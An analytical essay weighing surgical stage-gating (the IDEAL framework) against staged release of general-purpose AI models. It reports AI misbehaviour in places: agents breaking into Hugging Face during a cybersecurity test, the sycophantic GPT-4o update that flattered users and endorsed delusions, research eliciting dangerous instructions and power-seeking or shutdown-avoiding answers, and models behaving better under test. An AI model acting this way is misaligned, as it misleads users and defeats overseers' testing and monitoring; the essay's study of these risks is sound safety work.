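# Surgical Stage-Gating and the Release of General-Purpose AI: Where the Comparison Fails and What Survives

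## How new operations are staged and how AI models are released

A stage gate is a point at which something new cannot be used more widely until someone has judged that the evidence from limited use is sufficient. In drug regulation, for example, a manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the results of successive trials. No such regulator approves new operations, but since 2009 surgeons have had a framework, IDEAL, for taking a new procedure from its first patient to routine use in comparable steps. It is named after its five stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study.

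General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products, also come into use in steps. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example. The most capable general-purpose models at a given date are called frontier models. Their developers train them, use them in-house, test them for dangerous abilities and then release them to customers, sometimes starting with a small group. Judging whether stage gates like those in surgery could govern these releases requires a fair picture of both practices, and surgery is easier to start with because surgeons have written its stages down.

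### The origins of IDEAL

IDEAL grew out of meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009, on the difficulties of evaluating new operations. Unlike a pill, an operation varies with who provides it. Its result depends on the surgeon's skill, the rest of the team, and the care before and after, and surgeons keep changing a technique long after they start using it. Roberts, Zygun and colleagues (2019) explain in *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation* that this makes trials hard to time. A randomised trial that starts too early fixes in place a procedure its inventors are still improving, and may measure their inexperience instead of the worth of the operation. If it starts too late, surgeons have already made up their minds and will not assign patients to treatments at random.

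The Balliol group thought it might not be able to change how surgeons innovate, so it fitted its evaluation methods to the existing process. It published the framework in *The Lancet* in 2009. The IDEAL Collaboration's *Overview of the IDEAL Framework* still presents the stages as the ones a surgical innovation normally passes through, so IDEAL partly describes what surgeons do anyway and partly advises on how to study it.

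*No surgical innovation without evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) set out the current version of the framework, revised after two rounds of questionnaires and a meeting in Oxford. The 56 participants included surgeons, trial specialists, ethicists, journal editors, purchasers of healthcare and people from the device industry. The update added a preclinical phase and ethical guidance for each stage. It also recommended using registries from the first patient onwards, whereas the original had kept them for the end. A registry is a database meant to record every case of a procedure or device with its outcome, so that outcome rates can be calculated. The update also specified when a procedure is ready to move from each stage to the next, which is the part of the framework closest to a gate.

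### One operation through the five stages

Suppose a surgeon wants to try a new groin hernia repair that closes the gap in the abdominal wall with a flap of the patient's own tissue instead of the usual synthetic mesh. The operation needs no new drug or device, so only the surgeon's technique is new.

Before a new operation is tried on the first patient, researchers do preclinical work with simulators, cadavers, animals and tests of materials. Hirst and colleagues call this phase Pre-IDEAL, while the framework's version for medical devices has a formal stage 0. They say researchers should first carry out any feasible study that might reveal an avoidable risk to the first patient. The hernia surgeon practises on cadavers and measures how much pressure the flap will bear.

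Stage 1, Idea, is the first use in a human being. The question is what the new treatment consists of and why it is needed. One surgeon or a small team in a single hospital operates on one or a few highly selected patients, without comparing the results with another treatment. The surgeon writes a structured case report, detailed enough for an equally skilled colleague to repeat the operation, and discloses every adverse event. Some first uses are unplanned, because an emergency forces the surgeon to improvise. Hirst and colleagues want every first use on a public record, including failures, so that nobody repeats a harmful mistake, though they concede that fear of legal trouble may keep surgeons quiet. A procedure moves to the next stage only if there is evidence that it can be done, appears safe and might help. In the invented case, three patients whose mesh repairs have failed receive the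 flap. All three repairs hold at six weeks. One patient bleeds and needs a second operation, which the surgeon reports.

Stage 2a, Development, tests whether the technique has become stable enough for others to copy. A few surgeons treat a few tens of patients, usually in one institution if the innovation is a pure technique, though Roberts and colleagues, summarising the 2009 model, already place some of these surgeons outside the original hospital. The study is a prospective cohort, so the surgeons write the protocol first and then follow every patient from the operation onwards. They present the cases in order, leave none out, and record each change of technique or patient selection with its date and reason. A Dutch team did this for an operation that removes the oesophagus through the neck. *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* describes how the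 team divided the procedure into four phases and filled in a form after every case, with comments and points to improve.

Surgeons can also keep a running statistical check, and a simple one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If the acceptable failure rate is 5 per cent, each success lowers the total by 0.05 and each failure raises it by 0.95. When the total rises above a preset limit, the surgeons stop and look for the cause. In the invented case, two surgeons treat 30 patients. They widen the flap after the hernia returns in the sixth patient, and they change the stitch after the fourteenth. The last 12 patients all have the same operation, which is the sort of evidence that allows a move to other hospitals. The intended changes should be over by then, though small ones may follow.

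Stage 2b, Exploration, prepares for a randomised trial. Several hospitals take part, the number of patients commonly exceeds 100, and surgeons who did not help invent the operation are now learning it. The usual designs are a prospective cohort across the centres or a small randomised trial that tests feasibility. Surgeons must settle more questions before moving on than at any other stage. They must agree on what counts as the operation, which variants are acceptable and what standard of quality to require. They need to know how long the procedure takes to learn, so that a trial does not compare beginners in the new technique with experts in the old one. They must also decide which patients belong in the trial, what the comparison treatment is and which outcome will be used to judge the two treatments. Both surgeons and patients must be willing to accept random allocation.

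A stage 2b study can also show that the obvious trial would fail. Hirst and colleagues cite a 20-centre study of treatments for fibroids (benign growths in the womb), in which patients chose between removal of the womb, removal of the growths and focused ultrasound. Complications and early recovery differed so much between the treatments that nobody could claim to be uncertain about them. The difference in quality of life at six months was so small that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to detect it. That left recurrence after treatment as the question worth studying. The invented hernia repair goes through this stage more easily. Ten surgeons in six hospitals operate on 240 patients, and operating times level off after about a dozen operations each. The surgeons cannot agree about very obese patients, so they decide to leave them out of the trial. They choose chronic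 pain at one year as the main outcome.

Stage 3, Assessment, compares the new operation with current practice, typically in a randomised trial with many surgeons at many centres. It should come soon after the technique is stable and before its use is widespread, while surgeons and patients are still unsure which treatment is better (equipoise). Where randomisation is impossible, weaker designs are acceptable, such as comparing results before and after hospitals adopt the procedure, with statistical correction for known differences between patients. Stage 3 should produce sound evidence on relative effectiveness and a list of late or rare outcomes to watch for. For the flap repair, 20 hospitals randomly assign 600 patients, half to the flap and half to mesh. Fewer flap patients have chronic pain after a year, and hernias return about equally often in both groups.

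After that the operation enters ordinary practice, and stage 4, Long-term study, has no planned end. Every eligible patient may have the operation, and a registry follows the results. The registry is meant to catch rare or late harm, uneven quality between surgeons, and "indication creep", in which a treatment spreads to conditions or types of patient other than those it was meant for and tested on. Registries have a good record of catching such problems, including the failures of metal-on-metal hip implants. In the invented case, the registry shows after some years that the flap loses its blood supply in about one patient in 900. The trial was unlikely to find this, since a group of 300 flap patients has roughly a 72 per cent chance of containing no such case. The registry also shows that surgeons are offering the flap to very obese patients, who were excluded from the trial.

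### What surgeons may do without approval

IDEAL is a recommendation, so skipping a stage does not in itself break a rule, and uptake has been uneven. By contrast, a drug manufacturer in the United States or Canada needs the national regulator's approval before it first tests a new drug in humans and again before it sells the drug. Roberts and colleagues find no formal regulatory framework for a new operation unless the surgeon presents the work as research or uses a new drug or device. It is often unclear whether a departure from normal practice counts as research, and in North America the profession largely regulates itself on this question.

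Britain is similar. Cousins, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation*, point out that no dedicated body regulates surgical innovation as the medicines regulators do drugs, and that hospitals may offer new procedures under local oversight alone. They collected 113 policies from health service organisations in England and Wales. Six referred procedures never before performed anywhere to the hospital's own committee, and seven referred them to a research ethics committee. The IDEAL framework is stricter. Ota, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, summarise it as requiring ethical approval sometimes at stage 1, always from stage 2a to stage 3, and no longer at stage 4, when the operation counts as routine care. Even so, in many hospitals the surgeon with the tissue flap could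 have gone from the first patient to a full operating list with only local permission.

### From training to release

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which set how strongly the units affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, divides model development into steps that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples,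 reward good answers and penalise bad ones, testing it between rounds until it meets their specification.

Developers then build the model into a system with a chat window, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and access to the web and other tools. The Safety Report gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with an interface and other software. These additions change what a user can get out of the model, so the weights alone do not identify what is being used. A version is one fixed set of weights together with the instructions, tools and filters that the developer serves with it. Changing any of these makes a new version, even if the name users see stays the same.

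OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how the later steps can run. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Before the release, AI agents, which are models set up to act on a computer with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not one of these agents. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened isolation and monitoring. It held back a large run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

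A developer can use a model internally before any customer has access to it. The Safety Report also counts this as deployment, and outsiders and policymakers know little about it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block Astra and similar models from internal use. The evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Before release, testers try to establish what a model can do in dangerous fields and whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI measured Astra against its Preparedness Framework, in which the company sets its own thresholds of danger. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. During that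 test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, meaning roughly that the model, with the right tools and access, can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The other half of the testing covered the safeguards and included red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to get round a model's restrictions. In one set of these attempts, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It is usual for a company to run the tests and judge the results itself, as OpenAI did here. According to the Safety Report, twelve companies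 published or updated safety frameworks of this sort in 2025. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into law, but they remain largely voluntary.

A limited preview may come next. Astra went to a restricted set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers due to get access within days. After general release, people can use a model through the developer's own product or through another company's product. Other companies connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. A company that builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work is a deployer. A typical example is a firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced that Microsoft and Amazon would also offer the model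 through their cloud services, so a deployer need not deal with the developer directly.

After release, developers study complaints and performance figures, correct faults, and train the model a little further or connect it to new sources of facts, without repeating the costly first phase of training. OpenAI also runs automatic monitors on tasks in which Astra uses tools, and these can stop an action that looks unauthorised. The developer may withdraw a version eventually, or at once if something goes wrong, by refusing further requests to it. Its deployers must then find another.

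### Hosted models and open weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in this way because the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users only send requests and get answers. The developer can therefore watch how people use the model, block an account, tighten a filter for everyone in an afternoon, or switch a version off.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the numbers that make it up. People can then run the model on their own machines, train it further and build products on it without asking permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers and smaller firms gain a great deal from this. But users can also remove the safeguards more easily and use the model without the developer monitoring them. Even if the developer later publishes an improved model, it cannot recall the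 copies people have already downloaded.

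## What a stage gate needs in order to work

The case for releasing AI models in stages relies on an analogy with surgery. It assumes that staging protects patients because certain conditions hold in surgery, and that the release of general-purpose models meets the same conditions or that developers and governments could create them. If both assumptions are true, staging would probably protect the public from harmful models too. Judging either assumption requires knowing what the conditions are.

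A stage gate protects patients partly by limiting how many are exposed before surgeons can discover a danger. Suppose a new operation injures one patient in ten. If surgeons try it on 30 patients, they have a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury, and on average three patients are injured. If they start with 3,000 patients, they learn much the same thing, but about 300 are injured. The smaller trial saves people only if later patients would have had the same operation, somebody notices the injuries and connects them with it, and somebody then stops or changes it before the next 3,000 patients have it.

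### Six parts of a gate

IDEAL implies six requirements for a working stage gate. No IDEAL paper lists them in this form. The list is an interpretation made for this comparison, and another reader might divide it differently. The invented hernia repair illustrates what each requirement does.

| Part of the gate | In the hernia repair | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed object under test | The last 12 of the 30 development patients have the same flap and the same stitch | Surgeons credit one technique with the results of another |
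| A question | Can other surgeons copy the repair? Later, does it cause less chronic pain than mesh? | Nobody can say whether the evidence is sufficient |
| A limit on exposure | Three patients, then 30, then 240 | Harm reaches many people before anyone has seen it in a few |
| A competent operator | Surgeons who have each done about a dozen repairs | Beginners' mistakes look like faults in the operation |
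| A record of outcomes | Every case in order, failures included | Failures drop out of sight and nobody can calculate a rate |
| A decider who can refuse the next stage | A hospital or ethics committee that can withhold permission | Bad results change nothing |

IDEAL is least specific about who decides whether an operation moves to the next stage. Hirst and colleagues spell out the evidence each move requires, but the person who weighs it may be the surgeon who invented the operation.

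### What drug approval relies on

Drug regulation has a much stronger decider. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a regulator making a firm test its product, then using the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. This veto also gives the firm a reason to follow the regulator's rules for trials, because it cannot sell the drug without the results. A firm with other drugs in development also wants to keep the regulator's good opinion.

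Carpenter and Ezell find six conditions behind this arrangement:

- The product is identifiable, because the molecule that patients buy is the one that researchers tested.
- The firms are identifiable too.
- Testers know most of the harms to look for and can measure them. Liver damage, for example, has its own measurements and statistics.
- The regulator can observe testing, since every drug under study in the United States needs its permission.
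- It is hard to develop and sell a drug unnoticed, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products and providers.
- The industry has a manageable number of firms, and doctors and other professions help to enforce the rules.

Much of this matches the surgical list. An identifiable product is a fixed object, measurable risks let the regulator ask a definite question, and observable testing gives it a record. But Carpenter and Ezell pay more attention to detection, because a regulator cannot refuse something it does not know about.

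They find frontier AI a weak fit, first because the product is not fixed. Further training or new software around a model can change how dangerous it is, so it is unclear when a modified model needs fresh approval. These modifications also make evidence harder to pool. Researchers can combine thousands of patients' experiences with a hip implant because the implants are alike, but reports about differently modified models may not be comparable. The companies that train frontier models are well known for now, though cheaper training could add many more. Deployers also alter a model's risks, and they usually lack the developer's knowledge of the model and means of testing it.

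Risk is also harder to measure, and Carpenter and Ezell think this may be the most important obstacle. Experts can name some dangers but cannot put a probability on them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and there are other dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Red-teaming, like the stress tests that regulators use on financial institutions, favours scenarios that people have already imagined. The stress tests done before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

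Enforcement is the other main obstacle. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face nothing comparable. Data-centre owners might notice a large training run because it takes so much computing power, but a developer could move to a country with weaker rules. A gate at release may also come too late, because while a drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf with little risk of misuse, thieves may copy the weights of an unreleased model.

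Carpenter and Ezell do not claim these problems are permanent. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and firms had to prove effectiveness only after 1962, by which time pharmacology and statistics had improved. Even now the system falls short of its own rules. In one study Carpenter and Ezell cite, drug companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years after the FDA approved the drugs.

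### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Prominent figures have supported copying the FDA since at least 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, recommended it to Congress. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, made a similar proposal on a podcast. According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he wants developers to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies do with "about $1 billion worth of work". In a later interview, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he asked for "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. He compared the present approach to thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, and said it was the wrong way round to release products first and sue the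 makers afterwards.

Some heads of AI companies also want a body with real power. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also wants frontier models vetted before release, but by a body modelled on Wall Street's regulator.

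Opponents reply that delay also does harm. The newsletter Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who had said the administration might hold back advanced models until they were "proven safe". Its example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates that such delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but not for deaths caused by delaying a useful one, so they err towards caution. It adds that AI models have no single use to test for, that large companies can afford approval more easily than start-ups, and that requiring a licence for software that produces speech may violate the US constitution.

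The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a different criticism in July 2026, before Hinton's remarks. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) predicts that companies would capture an approval agency, that politicians would use it against firms they disliked, and that developers would face legal uncertainty. But he mainly criticizes what the government had just done without such an agency. It had set up a voluntary testing scheme, then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic shut both models down because the order was so hard to apply, and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. Londoño complains that nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. He considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but concedes that it offers due process, some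 predictability and oversight by Congress.

In the Anthropic case, the government could refuse a release but had not published a question for developers to answer. Londoño proposes that Congress set clear rules by statute. Alan al-Qareh, an analyst who replied to Hinton's proposal in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for artificial intelligence: is it a workable idea?*, would rather require developers to buy insurance from independent companies, which would assess the models' safety.

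Capture and political favouritism are serious objections to a particular decider, and delay is a serious drawback of a long test, but they are not reasons to dismiss evidence from limited use. Hinton's proposal faces a different problem, because statistics on benefit and harm come from large numbers of comparable cases, and a model has few of them before its release. IDEAL has several gates, and the early ones are less demanding, whereas both sides tend to picture a single gate between the laboratory and the public. A developer could follow IDEAL by starting with a small release to gather evidence that does not exist beforehand.

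### Why surgery may be the closer comparison

An operation resembles an AI model in some ways that a drug does not. Surgeons adopt a new operation while it is still being developed, whereas a drug company finishes developing a drug before doctors adopt it. Roberts and colleagues therefore conclude that new operations cannot go through approval and monitoring in strict sequence, as drugs do. AI developers also keep changing models after release. The results people get from a model depend partly on how well they use it, just as the results of an operation depend partly on the surgeon's skill. Most AI developers, like surgeons, can also introduce something new without a regulator's approval.

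In other respects, developers are more like drug companies. They supply one product to very many customers, and the biggest can afford extensive trials. Surgeons often cannot, because industry money is often unavailable for a new operation unless it involves a device, as Roberts and colleagues note. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but no manufacturer can recall an operation once surgeons across a country have learned it. But a trained surgeon is responsible for each operation and treats one patient at a time, while a model may answer millions of people with no professional present.

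### Two errors in comparing surgery with AI

Comparing IDEAL as written with AI as practised makes surgery look better than it is. Surgeons adopted damage control laparotomy, a shortened emergency operation for severe injuries, with very little evidence comparing it with the full operation. Roberts and colleagues also cite a count in which randomised trials made up 8.5 per cent of publications in three surgical journals in 2000 and 10 per cent in 2010.

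Even researchers who say they follow IDEAL often do so loosely. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 papers by such researchers. Thirty-six were case series, which usually describe a run of patients without a comparison group, and 41 came from a single centre. Researchers placed only two of their own studies at stage 3, and only one of those was a randomised trial. Stage 2b is supposed to involve several hospitals, but five of the six papers at that stage came from a single hospital. Twelve of the 48 mentioned no ethical or institutional approval. Using emerging safety results to decide when to move to the next stage is what makes IDEAL a gate, but only one paper gave such results as its reason for moving.

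Some of these findings are less damning than they look, because many new operations should stop early and the literature search ended in June 2020, only 11 years after the framework appeared. The review also left out surgeons who ignored the framework or published nothing, whose practice is probably even looser, so it cannot show how common IDEAL is across surgery.

Given the low uptake, much of surgery lacks an independent decider, so lacking one would not by itself make AI release a special case. The low uptake also weakens the first premise. The review gives little reason to think that voluntary stages hold back surgeons who want to go ahead, and so little reason to be confident that they would hold back AI companies.

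The other error is to list a difference between surgery and AI without showing that the gate depends on it. For example, surgeons cut into bodies and models process data, but none of the gate's six parts requires a body. Theft of weights does affect the gate, because a thief who can run a copy anywhere is no longer bound by the limit on exposure.

The speed of AI development is a less clear-cut objection to stage gates. *Out of Control* contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays in use. A two-year gate would be useless for such a model, but a three-week gate would take up about 6 per cent of a year's service. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how quickly testers can gather the evidence and whether the developer leaves the model unchanged while they do.

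## How many people are exposed at once, and who agreed to it

In the invented hernia repair, three patients have the flap before anyone else does. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated at a company conference in September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). This contrast combines four things, so it doesn't by itself rule out a workable limit on exposure for AI. The first is the number of people exposed. The second is how fast a new version spreads compared with how long it takes to notice a fault. The third is correlated failure, which means that every copy of a version has the same fault and can hurt many people in the same way at the same time. The fourth is reversibility, which covers whether the developer can withdraw the version and whether anyone can undo the harm.

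### What a run of clean cases rules out

If 30 patients have a new operation and none suffers a particular complication, the true complication rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n patients in a row avoid the complication is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate that makes this chance 5 per cent. That rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This 95 per cent upper bound for n cases with no events is called the rule of three.

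For 30 operations without the complication, the bound is 3/30, so the surgeon has ruled out only complications that affect more than about one patient in ten. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes 300 such operations. The rule also assumes that the operation stays the same, that the cases are independent and that somebody would have noticed the complication. Carpenter and Ezell list sample size among the things that make drug approval workable, since the required trials make harms more likely to occur often enough for ordinary statistics to measure them.

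### The same arithmetic for ChatGPT

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the figure of 1.2 billion weekly users counts people, not what they do. If each user has, conservatively, one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 1,200 times a week.

Ordinary testing has little chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of questions. By the rule of three, a thousand answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000, and a rate just below that would mean over three million failures a week. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure.

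A limited release could reveal the failure quickly. If OpenAI gave a new version to 1 per cent of its users, they would have 12 million conversations in the first week, and the failure would occur about 12 times. The chance of no failures that week would be less than one in 100,000. Releasing it to only a quarter of 1 per cent of users would still give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. A complication that affects one patient in 900 took years to appear in the hernia repair registry. Developers can therefore get a large enough sample much more easily than surgeons can, and holding the release at 1 per cent would prevent nearly 1,200 failures a week compared with a full release.

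Twelve bad conversations among 12 million a week are hard to notice. A surgeon can hardly miss a bleeding patient, but a user who gets false medical advice may believe it. If one affected user in a hundred complains, the developer will receive about one relevant complaint every eight weeks, mixed in with complaints about everything else. Automatic monitoring helps, but a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise about 1,200 false alarms a week, along with at most 12 real ones.

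### Forecasting failures too rare for a test to show

Researchers have tried to get more information out of small tests. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use the variation in a model's answers to the same question. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a thousand attempts. The researchers call the probability that a question produces the unwanted behaviour the question's elicitation probability. A tester who takes one answer per question would record only a refusal, whereas the elicitation probability also shows how close the question came to producing that behaviour.

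Much of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest one grows as the number of questions increases. They found that its negative logarithm roughly follows a power law, shrinking by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, suppose the most effective of 100 questions works once in a million attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 20,000. The negative logarithms are 13.8 and 9.9, a ratio of 0.72. If the pattern holds, the best of 10,000 questions will work about once in 1,200 attempts, and the best of 100,000 about once in 160. To make forecasts, they plot the ten highest values from the test on scales that make the power law straight, fit a line to them, and extend it.

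In their main experiment, a Claude model wrote 100,000 questions designed to extract instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then measured how likely several Anthropic models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tried for the most dangerous question, the share was 72 per cent. Their forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are the worse error here because they falsely reassure developers.

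The forecasts also did fairly well on another kind of behaviour. The researchers gave a model many standing instructions, of the kind a deployer writes, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They concede that the model may behave differently in open-ended use than its answers suggest.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since a forecast of 1,200 failures a week would be compatible with 120 or 12,000. Nobody has checked the method against billions of real conversations, because the experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask after release, but attackers adapt and users find new uses. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test questions from past use or a small beta test, which is another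 argument for a limited release.

More recent papers mostly try to measure rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines steering, which alters a model's internal activity, with established statistics for rare events to estimate how often a model would produce harmful answers in a given context. This takes far fewer samples than asking the model repeatedly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates the probability of individual rare events, and cautions that finding a failure does not show how frequent it is. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment before release becomes imprecise when events are rare enough. The paper's own method provoked 12 models into consuming extreme amounts of computing resources and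 estimated how likely this was with ordinary prompts. All these methods make it easier to estimate at a stage gate how often a bad behaviour would occur, but somebody has to specify the behaviour first.

### Faults that every copy shares

The estimate of 12 failures a week assumes that conversations fail independently. Surgical slips are often independent, since a surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel injures one patient and surgeons elsewhere do not make the same cut. But a fault in a version of a model is present in every copy, including those in the products of unrelated deployers. A jailbreak, which is a trick for getting round the safeguards, may succeed only once in a million conversations because hardly anyone knows it. Once somebody posts it online, it may succeed for everyone who copies it, and the rate measured during a limited release becomes a poor guide to the current rate.

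A small release also does not reveal faults whose trigger has not yet occurred. Suppose a version handles dates wrongly on 29 February. Testers could study a billion conversations in October without finding the fault, and then every calendar product that uses the version would fail on the same day.

Surgery has shared faults too. The invented flap sometimes loses its blood supply because of its design, whoever performs the operation. Identical copies also have advantages for a developer, because what testers learn from one copy applies to all the others served in the same way, and one correction can repair them all, whereas surgeons need retraining one by one. Even with correlated failure, then, a stage gate is still useful against faults that appear in ordinary use. It is much less useful against faults that appear only in a rare event or when a clever attacker exploits them. For these,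 a developer needs to attack the system deliberately before release and respond quickly afterwards.

### How fast keyhole gallbladder surgery spread

New operations can spread quickly. Surgeons began removing gallbladders through small incisions, with a camera, in the mid-1980s. By the early 1990s American surgeons were using this keyhole method for most gallbladder removals. Patients had less pain and went home sooner, so they asked for it, and many surgeons learned it on short courses. Bile duct injuries, which can lead to further operations and lasting liver damage, became more common. Commonly cited estimates are around one in 200 for keyhole removals in those years and one or two in 1,000 for open surgery.

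At an injury rate of one in 200, a surgeon had an 86 per cent chance of doing 30 operations without injuring a bile duct. Most beginners would therefore have seen nothing wrong, and researchers saw the increase in injuries only when they pooled many surgeons' results. By then the operation was popular and, for most patients, better than the old one, which made a large randomised comparison hard to arrange. Roberts and colleagues describe similar pressure in the repair of swollen aortas. Even younger patients fit for open surgery may refuse it after hearing about the less invasive repair from friends or the media, although that repair requires lifelong monitoring and may have worse long-term results.

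Thousands of surgeons decided separately to adopt the keyhole method, and nobody could slow them all down. But the developer of a hosted model can decide how fast a version spreads, and can release it over two months as easily as two days. The speed at which AI can spread is therefore a weaker objection to staging its release than it first appears, provided the developer accepts a delay or somebody can impose one.

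### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over two days, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

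OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Surgeons who discovered a fault in a technique could not have stopped its use everywhere within a week. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a great many may have talked to the faulty version in the meantime, and restoring the old version did not help any who had already acted on bad advice.

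Before the full release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups and compares the results. The users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI later judged that these ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the update's changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

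Adding users to the A/B test would probably not have helped, because the fault was pleasing users, so their approval was a poor measure of it. On the six-part checklist, OpenAI had a limit on exposure and a record, but it asked the wrong question. It also had a decision-maker who could refuse, but that person overruled testers who had better evidence. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.

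The quick withdrawal also depended on OpenAI having kept the old version and control of the weights. A developer that releases open weights cannot reverse the release. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug approval is similarly reversible, since a regulator can take a medicine off the market. In both cases, withdrawal prevents further exposure but does not undo existing injuries.

### Who agrees to the risk

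Before an operation, a surgeon explains the risks and the patient can refuse. If the operation is very new, the surgeon can admit that nobody knows the complication rate. ChatGPT users had no such conversation before the April 2025 update. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later acknowledged that it had put too little in the release notes. Informing users better would be fairly easy. Volunteers would at least know they were testing something if they joined the "alpha" phase that OpenAI said it planned to introduce, in some cases, to get feedback before launch.

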